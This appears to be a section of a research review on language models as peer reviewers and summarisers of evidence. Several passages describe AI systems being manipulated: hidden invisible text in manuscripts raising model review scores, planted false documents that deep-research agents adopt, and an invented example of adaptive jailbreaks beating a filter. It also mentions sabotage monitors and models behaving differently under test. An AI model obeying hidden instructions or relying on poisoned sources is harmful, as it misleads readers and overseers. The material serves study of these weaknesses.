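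These ratings show how useful people found the reviews, which may differ from how accurate the reviews were. People chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from the model. Just over half of the responses came from authors, who preferred the AI reviews more strongly than the committee did. Human reviews include a rating that can get a paper rejected, but the AI reviews had no rating, so authors had less reason to resent them.

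Committee members had more mixed views on what the AI reviews added. About 47% agreed that the review found concerns a human would have difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking and excessive length.

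Biswas and colleagues also tested the pilot's system on papers with known errors. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, made 783 altered copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, planting one error in each. The system reviewed every copy, and a model then judged whether the review had identified the planted error. For comparison, the team generated reviews with a single prompt. The table gives the share of errors found.

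| Type of planted error | Altered papers | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The system was best at finding mistakes in mathematics, algorithms and experiments, and worst at finding significance errors, as the journal's founders would expect. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of these errors, but the finished reviews included only 45%, so the model dropped some when it combined its notes. The single prompt, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot, missed about three-quarters of the significance errors.

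No human reviewers took the test, so nobody knows how 64% compares with a typical reviewer's score. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a system that listed every conceivable problem would do well, even though nitpicking was one of the main complaints about the real reviews. Errors that a model plants may also be easier to find than researchers' own mistakes.

A smaller test in medicine found similar strengths. According to the Alignment journal, the medical journal *NEJM AI* used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as extra reviewers of clinical trials. The models flagged implausible justifications of sample size and incomplete descriptions of randomisation that some human reviewers had missed. But the editors had already judged all of these papers likely to be accepted, so the test gives little evidence of how the models would handle bad papers.

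### Ratings of whole papers

In machine learning, language models' overall ratings of papers are loosely related to those of experts. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares reviews by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with human reviews of 300 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. All three models gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones. Human reviewers also rated papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters, but none of the models did. Google's Gemini gave fairly high scores to some rejected papers.

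Some measures of agreement make models look better than they are. *Style over Substance?* (2026) covers 504 papers from the same conference and scores agreement as one minus the gap between two ratings, with ratings scaled from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.88 and a human reviewer 0.84, both measured against the average of the paper's other human reviewers. The higher score does not show that the model is the better reviewer. If humans rated one paper 4 out of 10 and another 6, a reviewer who gave both papers 5 would score 0.90 without telling them apart.

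Sonnet 4.6 scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect judge of quality would not reach 100%, because conference decisions are noisy.

Models seem to have the most difficulty with weak papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compares fully machine-written conference reviews with human ones, sorting the papers by one human reviewer's rating. The machine-written reviews gave higher scores at every level of quality, and their soundness scores barely rose as the papers improved. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) finds that open-weight models agree well with people about papers that people rate highly, but can let weak ones through an initial screening. The simple prompts that many people use may be one reason. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that models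 reviewing without special training tend to give overly positive and generic feedback.

A newer model can be stricter without being better at ranking papers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tests models on finance and accounting papers. GPT-5 scored every paper lower for correctness than GPT-4o did, by an average of 1.74 points for the finance papers. It also gave lower scores on average for originality and significance, but it did not close the gap GPT-4o had shown on those two criteria.

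The best result for models comes from economics and social science. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers and publishes their evaluations. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 45 of these papers and the experts' rubric to GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The experts and the model rated each paper from 0 to 100 against other recent research in its area, overall and on six narrower criteria.

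GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average, and two experts rating the same paper had a correlation of 0.43. This comparison favors the model, because an average of about two experts' ratings is less noisy than one expert's rating. After correcting for this, the model's correlation is 0.44, almost the same as the experts'. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few papers, and the experts' correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66.

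GPT-5 Pro did worse than the experts on Pearson's correlation (0.34 against 0.57), which, unlike a rank correlation, takes account of how far apart the ratings are. The model rated very good and very bad papers closer to the middle of the scale than the experts did, and its ratings were 6.4 points higher on average. Klotzbücher and colleagues suspect that the model's training discouraged extreme answers.

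The narrower criteria matter more for appraisal. On methods, the model's ratings correlated at 0.54 with the experts' average, while the experts' ratings correlated at 0.36 with each other. On how well the evidence supported the claims, which is close to what appraisal means, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.40. These figures are uncorrected, so the model was probably slightly worse than a second expert on that criterion. On open science, the model rated papers 17 points lower than the experts did, but the experts' ratings were unrelated to each other, so there was no settled judgement for it to match.

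For 14 of the papers, Klotzbücher and colleagues compared written criticisms from a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, with the experts' criticisms. The model raised nearly all the concerns the experts had agreed on for some papers, but missed important ones for others. GPT-5.2 Pro also determined which criticisms matched, so it was partly evaluating its own output. The team could not rule out that the models' training data included the papers or discussions of them.

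### Judging ideas before there are results

The proposals in the AI safety test had no results to check, and a much larger study shows the same weakness in other sciences. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists to judge hypotheses that AI models had written about the research question in their own recent preprint. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Each scientist received five hypotheses and was asked to rate each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt it. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

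The team then gave the scientists' rubric to Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, all from 2025. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. Deep Research, which can search the literature, did best. The models mostly chose scores in the upper middle of the scale, as GPT-5 Pro had done with finished papers. Telling them to use extreme scores when justified made little difference.

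The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, so some of the disagreement may reflect their tastes. But a model can learn part of that taste. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on the scientists' ratings. When choosing which of two biology hypotheses a scientist had rated more novel, it was right 69% of the time, while the models without this training were close to chance. As a rough comparison, two reviewers at scientific conferences agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time.

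The main finding is that every model tested proposed fewer null hypotheses (claims that one thing has no effect on another) than people did. The high scores in the ICLR tests suggest that models are similarly reluctant to reject bad papers, but the finding about hypotheses does not show this.

### Which checks carry over to AI safety

The Alignment journal's founders doubt that checks from clinical trials can be reused for safety papers, and they have similar doubts about checks built for standard machine-learning benchmarks. Nobody seems to have tested on safety papers whether they are right, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

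The AAAI-26 system instructed GPT-5, when assessing significance, to look for related work at leading venues and to disregard preprints and other work that wasn't peer reviewed. That rule is sensible in some fields, but in AI safety it would exclude the preprint and the forum post that raised the main doubts about inoculation prompting, and readers of the finished review would not know that anything was missing.

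Bao's training experiment, by contrast, suggests that scientists in different fields share much of their idea of a good hypothesis, because models trained on one field were only slightly better than a single model trained on all of them. But none of the fields was computer science, and the experiment provides no evidence about methods for checking results.

How well a model reviews a safety paper probably depends more on the type of paper than on the field. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the EA Forum, separates empirical alignment research from conceptual work. Empirical work resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because people mainly have to think through the argument. A benchmark paper contains statistics and often code, so a system like AAAI's could check its calculations as it would for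 any other machine-learning paper. An argument about whether future models would hide their goals contains few passages that an editor could confidently call wrong.

Showing a model examples of expert judgement may not help much. When Baig and colleagues added examples of researchers' earlier preferences to the prompt, some models improved and others got worse. The models' explanations often relied on which techniques a particular researcher liked. This might work for predicting one person's scores, but it would fail on a method the examples didn't cover.

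### Whether models could replace reviewers

Some people expect models to take over reviewing despite these weaknesses. In *Can AI Judge Study Quality?*, Spichak (2026) interviewed Oded Rechavi, a cofounder of QED Science, which makes an AI tool for assessing manuscripts. Rechavi expects AI to "dominate review in the future for sure" because, he says, it is better at the job and can handle more papers. In July 2026 the company published a ranking of the top 1% of recent preprints, as rated by its tool.

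Rechavi's team asked experts about 100 preprints that the tool had rated very differently from the journals that later published them. The experts reached a confident verdict on 70 of them and agreed with the tool rather than the journal more than 64% of the time. This is decent evidence that the tool's score is a better guide than a journal's prestige, at least where the two disagree, but it does not show that the tool can match a reviewer who has read the paper. Sina Booeshaghi, a researcher at Berkeley, found the score's correlations with journals inconsistent and criticised the company for keeping its code private.

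*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) makes a stronger case. Its researchers built an automated reviewer and compared its decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's own. The reviewer agreed with human assessments about as often as human reviewers agreed with each other in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large conference. The researchers then used it to grade papers written by their own AI system and reported that newer models wrote better ones. Any bias in the reviewer, such as a preference for machine-written papers, would also distort that result.

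A model that matches a typical reviewer would not be enough to replace a panel. Conferences assign several people to each paper because individuals disagree, and some of their mistakes cancel out. If one model reviewed every paper, its mistakes would all go in the same direction, such as scoring bad papers too close to the middle of the scale. Using several models might not solve this, since models from three companies all failed to separate the best ICLR papers from the merely good. Klotzbücher and colleagues consider GPT-5 Pro comparable to an additional expert but still argue against fully automating peer review. They also warn that authors could hide instructions to the model in a manuscript, and cite an experiment in which invisible text raised a model's review scores.

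The evidence so far mostly supports the journal's narrower plan for finding checkable errors. Its founders describe models as limited at judging whole papers, but GPT-5 Pro ranked The Unjournal's papers about as well as a second expert would. GPT-5 Pro's ratings were least reliable at the extremes, where an editor most needs them. No similar comparison exists for safety papers.

Experts may also be an imperfect standard in AI safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect research by AI agents to contain undetected errors, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. A model that learned to review by imitating experts could learn the same flaws in judgement.

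## Whether models give weak studies less weight in a summary

Someone who summarises several studies has to notice which ones are weak and give them less weight in the conclusion. People often do only the first, listing a study's flaws in one paragraph and repeating its result as fact in the next. A language model could do the same, so a model that rates single papers well, as GPT-5 Pro did with The Unjournal's working papers, may still summarise them badly.

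Models are inconsistent at judging the quality of research. *SoundnessBench* (2026) replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound research proposals with ones from a different field. Models could detect these obvious mismatches but were too lenient on the subtler flaws found in real proposals. With a more aggressive prompt, they rejected more than 60% of the sound proposals on average. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 classified the quality of the evidence correctly 38.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the older GPT-4o mini.

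### The same studies, different conclusions

The most thorough test of the second ability comes from medicine. For *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews. Three annotators turned the reviews' conclusions into 284 questions, each comparing an outcome under two treatments. The possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect (the reviewers analysed the data but could not draw a firm conclusion) and insufficient data (there was too little to analyse).

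Twenty-four models received the studies behind each conclusion and only had to read them and reach the reviewers' answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched it on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. All 24 models got the same 53 questions wrong. Reasoning models were not consistently better than others, and extra training on medical text mostly made models worse.

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where they often answered "no difference" instead. One question was whether letting pupils and staff attend school with daily tests after contact with a COVID-19 case led to more infections than isolating them for ten days. In the only trial, the rate of symptomatic infection was 4% lower with daily testing, but the true figure could plausibly have been from 25% lower to 22% higher, and many staff test results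 were missing. Cochrane's reviewers therefore called the effect uncertain, but none of the 24 models did. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper, yet it answered "no difference" and mentioned neither the wide range nor the missing results.

This mistake would matter in AI safety, where many studies test for a behavior and do not find it. If a team runs a model 20 times and sees no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. A summary that presents "no sabotage" as a property of the model makes an uncertain result look reassuring.

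### Missing scepticism or harder questions

Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies. The models were more accurate when Cochrane's reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain and when a larger share of the source studies agreed with the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source study agreed and 41% when none did. On this interpretation, the models follow what the studies report, even when the reviewers had reason to doubt them.

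The 92% and 41% are weaker evidence than they look, because the team used DeepSeek V3 itself to classify which sources agreed with the review. They gave it one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. So the 92% means that when the model got the right answer from each study separately, it nearly always got it from all of them together. For a question with only one source, the two tests are almost the same. A study could count as disagreeing because it had a flaw that the reviewers spotted, was too small to show an effect on its own, or was misread by the model.

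The link with certainty has a similar problem. Reviewers mostly give the answers "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" when the evidence is poor, so a model that rarely gives those answers will do worse on low-certainty questions even if the quality of the evidence doesn't affect its answers. The team had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and used abstracts for the rest, which seldom show how a trial concealed allocation or how many patients dropped out. The best models usually did better with full texts. No human experts answered the same questions from the same documents, so nobody knows how well a sceptical person would have done.

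Some errors went the other way. Two trials of drains after surgery conflicted on whether fluid collected in the body. The reviewers pooled them and found no overall difference. DeepSeek V3 noticed the conflict and answered "uncertain effect", which shows too much doubt, or at least an inability to combine the numbers.

To test whether instructions would help, the researchers wrote a second prompt that told each model to describe every study's design and population, grade its evidence using a standard table, and then answer from these notes. The models were still less accurate when the evidence was less certain. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. This is decent evidence that asking models for grades is not enough. But the table ranks studies mainly by type, with randomised trials near the top and expert opinion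 at the bottom, so most trials in a Cochrane review would probably get similar grades. The final step also didn't tell the models how a low grade should affect the answer.

MedEvidence therefore shows that the models of its time often failed to reach reviewers' conclusions and were bad at giving "uncertain" as an answer. It is unclear how much of this came from ignoring study quality. A cleaner test would change one study's methods from sound to flawed, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model's conclusion changed.

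### Newer models

All 24 models in MedEvidence date from early 2025 or before. Later models are much more capable, but two tests from autumn 2026 suggest that weighing evidence is still a weakness.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene. They then showed the models up to 16 related experimental results and asked how likely the hypothesis was. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about 75% of the time, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

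When Igoe and colleagues revealed the results one by one, every model changed its estimate by more than the evidence justified. The models also disagreed with expert biologists about which results mattered. In the genetics questions, all of them gave too much weight to one kind of indirect evidence. In the drug questions, Opus 5 preferred broad summary figures to the specific measurements that experts considered more relevant. An open-weight model that the team trained on such forecasts adjusted its estimates by about the right amount, so training can reduce the excessive changes. Because the evidence consisted of short structured entries, the test measured whether models recognise relevant results, not whether they recognise badly run experiments.

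The other test, in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), had three tools read 102 whole papers that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms. A published human review had found that 18 of the papers discuss the plume in substance and 84 only mention it in passing. In one task, which was to classify each paper, all three tools recognised the 18 substantial ones, but Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) also classed 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) 77% and Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) 40%.

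In a second task, the tools wrote a synthesis, with instructions to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions. Their earlier classifications were a poor guide to what they cited. Claude Code had been the best at spotting passing mentions but cited 61 of the 84 passing mentions, while Codex had been the worst and cited only 14. Citations are only a rough measure of weight, because a summary can cite a study without relying on it much, and a passing mention can be good support for a small point. The results still suggest that rating studies and using them in a summary are separate skills, and that testing a model on the first is a poor way to predict how it will do on the second.

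### One misleading document

A deep research agent searches for sources over many steps and writes a cited report, so it has to judge its sources as it goes. Two teams tested this judgment in July 2026 by adding false documents to the material agents could find.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, prepared a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, then ran two open-source agents on the tasks, each with three different models. None of the finished reports endorsed the false conclusion when no false documents were available, but 54.7% did when one was.

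Before the experiment, Zhu's team asked five models with web search whether each document was misleading, and kept only the documents that all five recognised as misleading. Three of the five, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, also ran the agents in the experiment, and they adopted the documents' false conclusions while doing research. This is the clearest evidence that a model can rely on a bad source even after identifying it as misleading when asked.

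The agents treated some sources as better than others, based partly on appearance. They adopted the false document's conclusion in 61% of reports when it looked like a research paper, compared with 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. Timing had a larger effect. The rate was 85.5% when the document appeared just before the agent wrote its report and 40.5% when it was there from the start, perhaps because later searches could contradict it.

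Safeguards helped, but not reliably. Without them, 60–76% of reports from one of the two agents adopted the false conclusion. Telling the agent to treat everything it found as unverified until other sources confirmed it lowered the range to 37–57%. The range was 20–58% when a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, and 15–62% with both safeguards. The 62% came from Intern-S1-Pro, which did worse with both safeguards than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same polluted material and could find the false document again.

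*DRNoise* (2026) comes closer to a clean test than MedEvidence does, because it keeps the question and the true evidence the same and changes only one document. Each of its 100 tasks requires the agent to combine several records to find an answer, such as which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered every March shipment on time. The second version of each task adds a document that directly states a wrong answer.

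| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 6% | 61% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in four of the five models. Qwen3-32B had a small drop, but this does not show that it is robust, because it could solve few of the tasks to begin with.

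GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in all 100 runs, so it had some reason to doubt the false answer. But it searched less when the false answer was available, an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1, and it collected a complete set of records for one version of the proof in only 16% of runs, down from 45%. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the score to 67, although whoever wrote them already knew what kind of trap to expect. When GPT-5.4 received all the records together with the false document and did not have to search, it scored 91.

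GPT-5.4 could weigh the evidence when someone else had gathered it. Its problems came mainly from deciding when to stop searching. Anyone who uses a model to summarise safety research would therefore probably get better results by collecting the papers first, because a company's announcement can state in one line what a reader would have to piece together from several tables in the paper.

Both tests used false documents, whereas most weak studies report real results that justify less than their authors think. An agent that repeats an invented finding will probably also repeat a finding from a study with 20 test prompts, but the rates above don't show how often. A small study that reports its sample size might be easier to discount than a confidently written fabrication.

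### Studies the agent never reads

An agent gives no weight to a study it does not open. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the result. An early finding can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more documents on the same side and stop before it finds evidence for the other side. Every citation in the report can then be accurate even though the studies cited are a one-sided sample.

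In one experiment, researchers scored medical studies from −1 (the treatment lowers the outcome) to +1 (it raises it). They had two small open-weight models search a fixed set of studies for each of 200 questions, and changed only the order of the search results. Putting the studies from one side first instead of the other shifted the average score of what the models read by 0.24.

The effect was larger in a public research agent that searched documents for and against 36 claims. In 49% of runs, the first two documents the agent opened had a different overall direction (for, against or neutral) from the full set. Xiao and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that began with the same query but received the results in opposite orders. By the fourth search, 75% of the pairs had read different documents.

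Xiao's team developed a correction that estimates what the full set of documents would have shown. It cut the error by 60% for the public agent but only 9% on the medical questions. It needs a log of how likely the agent was to choose each document, which an ordinary chatbot user does not have. It also estimates an equal-weight average of all the documents, so in this form even a perfect correction would count a weak study as much as a strong one. The method allows quality weights, but someone has to supply them.

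Researchers can also explicitly ask a model to pick the best papers from a long list. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) collected 280 papers on how food systems change. Two researchers rated each paper from one to three stars for relevance, methods and originality, and so did ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.31. The published kappas between a researcher and a model were −0.008 for ChatGPT and 0.172 for Claude. The models' ratings also varied less from paper to paper than the researchers' did.

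The researchers and Claude each selected 31 top papers, and six were on both lists, compared with about three expected by chance. Claude then used the same instructions to write a review from each list. It wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review from its own list and a critical one, with attention to power, from the researchers' list, though nobody had asked for either approach. Claude also left out 11 of the papers the researchers had selected, and its reviews did not distinguish well between stronger and weaker studies.

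The study covered one topic in social science, and the team judged the reviews itself. Human agreement was 0.31, so two other researchers might also have chosen quite different lists. In AI safety, researchers disagreed about proposals almost as often as chance would predict, so the choice of papers probably depends just as much on who makes it. A summary should therefore list the papers the model considered and rejected, as well as those it cites.

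### Counting studies and weighing them

The crudest way to combine studies is to count how many support a claim and how many oppose it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists this "vote counting" as a failure because it gives studies equal weight even when their quality and size differ greatly. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of 2,289 machine-learning studies, does count votes, but treats the counts as a way to generate hypotheses. It rates the certainty as low or very low for every claim that one family of methods beats another.

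Models are not always more likely to accept a false claim when more documents repeat it. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, five false documents persuaded the open-source agents only slightly more often than one did (58.3% against 54.7%). But Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three. Models can also give repetition too much weight. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) set credible sources, such as a civil registry, against social media accounts, and found that Google's Gemma models tended to favour a claim that a weak source repeated. Telling the models to consider credibility and repetition reduced this tendency but did not remove it. One of the weather syntheses described the Spanish plume as warm, moist air, a mistake that several of the 102 articles make. According to the paper that first described it, the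 plume is dry air above a moist layer.

The same experiment may also appear in several documents. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and four small open-weight models on medical reports and concludes that models can still give a trial too much credit even when they recognise that several reports come from it. Repeated reporting is likely to be common in AI safety, where one set of results can appear in a blog post, a preprint and a system card.

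Suppose a company sells a filter that is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A search finds five invented but typical studies:

| Study | How the researchers attacked the model | Harmful requests | Successful attacks, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company's blog post | Known jailbreaks from a public list | 200 | 40%, 10% |
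| 2. The company's preprint | The experiment from the blog post | The same 200 | 40%, 10% |
| 3. A university team | Known jailbreaks | 100 | 35%, 14% |
| 4. A start-up | Known jailbreaks | 100 | 30%, 12% |
| 5. An independent team | Up to 20 rewrites of each request, adapted to get past the filter, with two people checking the scoring | 200 | 80%, 77% |

Counting studies gives four in favor of the filter and one against, which leads to the summary "Most research finds that the filter works." Averaging the results by number of requests looks more rigorous and gives a fall of about 21 percentage points, or 17.5 without the duplicate. Neither average describes any one type of attacker, because both mix people who paste in old jailbreaks with people who try to beat this particular filter.

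Weighing studies starts with what each one could have found. Studies 1, 3 and 4 are separate experiments that all show the filter blocks most known jailbreaks. None tested attackers who adapt, so they are not evidence against study 5. Study 5 did, and found a fall of three points. With 200 requests, the true change could plausibly be anything from an 11-point fall to a 5-point rise. The summary should read: "The filter stops most known jailbreaks. One well-designed study found little or no protection against attackers who adapt to it, and nobody has repeated that study."

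Trusting only the best-designed study would also be a mistake. For a reader who runs a school and worries about pupils copying jailbreaks from the web, studies 3 and 4 are more direct evidence, and the conclusion "the filter doesn't work" would be misleading. A model can't determine which finding to put first if it hasn't been told who the reader is, but it can report both.

Removing a study is a quick way to tell whether a model counted, averaged or weighed the evidence. Without the company's preprint, the count falls to three against one and the average changes, but a weighed summary reaches the same conclusion because the preprint added no new experiment. Without study 5, the count becomes unanimous, but a weighed summary would have to include the caveat that nobody has tested the filter against attackers who adapt.

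## How summaries overstate findings and lose caveats

A model can read the right studies, weigh each one sensibly and still write a sentence that claims more than any of them found. In the invented example of the jailbreak filter, a summary would overstate the finding if it left the word "known" out of "The filter stops most known jailbreaks." This can happen with a single sound study, so it is a separate problem from failing to discount weak ones.

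### Four ways to claim too much

The table gives an invented AI safety example of each.

| Change | What the researchers found | What the summary reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wider population | An attack worked on one model in a given set-up. | Models are vulnerable to the attack. |
| Dropped condition | A monitor caught 90% of an agent's sabotage attempts when it could read the agent's written reasoning. | The monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts. |
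| Stronger verb | The results suggest that the model may behave differently during tests. | The results prove that the model behaves differently during tests. |
| Cause instead of correlation | Models from companies with larger safety teams refused more harmful requests. | Hiring more safety staff makes models refuse more harmful requests. |

The sentences on the right may be true, but these studies would not show it. A developer whose agent writes no reasoning might rely on the monitor to catch 90% of sabotage attempts, although nobody has tested it on such an agent. Each change takes only a few words, and the citation still leads to a real paper that supports part of the sentence, so a reader who only checks that the paper exists will not notice.

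### Summaries of single papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Claude 2 in January 2024, and in March 2025 added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's chatbot. The models wrote 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles.

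Two experts looked for three signs of a broad conclusion: a statement about a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), the present tense, and a recommendation. One trial had found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the dose, the duration and the comparison.

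Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one after a plain request and after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
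| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made every model worse except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. Turning off most of the randomness in a model's output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chatbot apps don't offer that setting.

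They also recommend Claude, because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That is weak reassurance about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 40 broad conclusions to ChatGPT-4.5's 41, even though only ChatGPT-4.5's result was significant at the usual 5% threshold.

The study's best-known figure, that models were nearly five times as likely as people to overgeneralise, comes from a smaller comparison in which GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is larger than the ratio of the probabilities. If 20% of the expert summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times as many. The models still did clearly worse than the experts, though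 they might have compared better with press officers who had an incentive to promote research.

The counts mix serious changes with trivial ones. Writing that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats, when the study found that it "did not", counts as a broader claim. But "The monitor caught 90% of sabotage attempts" leaves out the condition and could still count as a restricted conclusion, because it is in the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee also used the original wording as the standard and did not check whether the broader claims were justified.

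Some summaries of single papers are accurate. Two annotators checked 223 statements that a language model had written about papers' contributions for *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark of nearly 45,000 papers. They found that 91.7% were fully supported by the paper and none were unsupported, although such statements mostly repeat what researchers claim about their own work.

### Claim smoothing in research reports

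Combining papers gives a model more chances to overstate. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use "smoothing" for a conclusion that some of the cited evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. They measure it in four steps, using GPT-5 mini for the first three and GPT-5 for the last:

1. Extract the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their hedges intact.
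2. For each conclusion, search the full text of every document the report cites. A "support" agent collects evidence for the conclusion, and a "skeptic" agent collects evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. Group the evidence by topic, so that findings about cost, for example, sit beside other findings about cost.
4. Decide the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence. A conclusion scores 1 if it needs no change, 2 if it needs an added caveat, 3 if its scope or confidence has to change, 4 if it should be much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 if it needs replacing.

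The method does not score a prediction by counting the items for and against it. One report predicted that reinforcement learning with rewards a program can check would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The agents found 61 items that supported the prediction and 77 that weighed against it, yet it scored 2. Most of the objections concerned where the technique works, so adding one limitation was enough to address them.

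The team tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The largest set, ResearcherBench, has 65 questions about AI research, so it is the closest of these tests to AI safety. For each system, the table gives the share of conclusions on that set that scored at least 3 and at least 4, and the share of cited pages the system opened.

| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more | Cited pages opened |
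|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | not known |

The other three sets gave similar results. On every set, at least 22% of each system's conclusions were at 3 or above, and for the April 2026 version of Gemini Deep Research the share was at least 85%. Gemini Deep Research also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, but individual systems did not smooth noticeably more when they cited more.

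Many of the errors match those in the table of invented examples. One report described advantages that some image models had shown in particular comparisons as properties of the whole family. Others used phrases such as "definitively proves". Another kind of error comes from combining several sources. One report named three techniques that each make a model cheaper to run, then concluded that using all three would keep costs under control, although nobody had tested them together. A summary of AI safety research could make the same mistake with three safeguards that each block some attacks, since all three might miss the same ones.

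The user's question also affected the summaries. When asked which of two approaches was more promising, the systems tended to pick one and leave out the caveats that would have weakened that choice.

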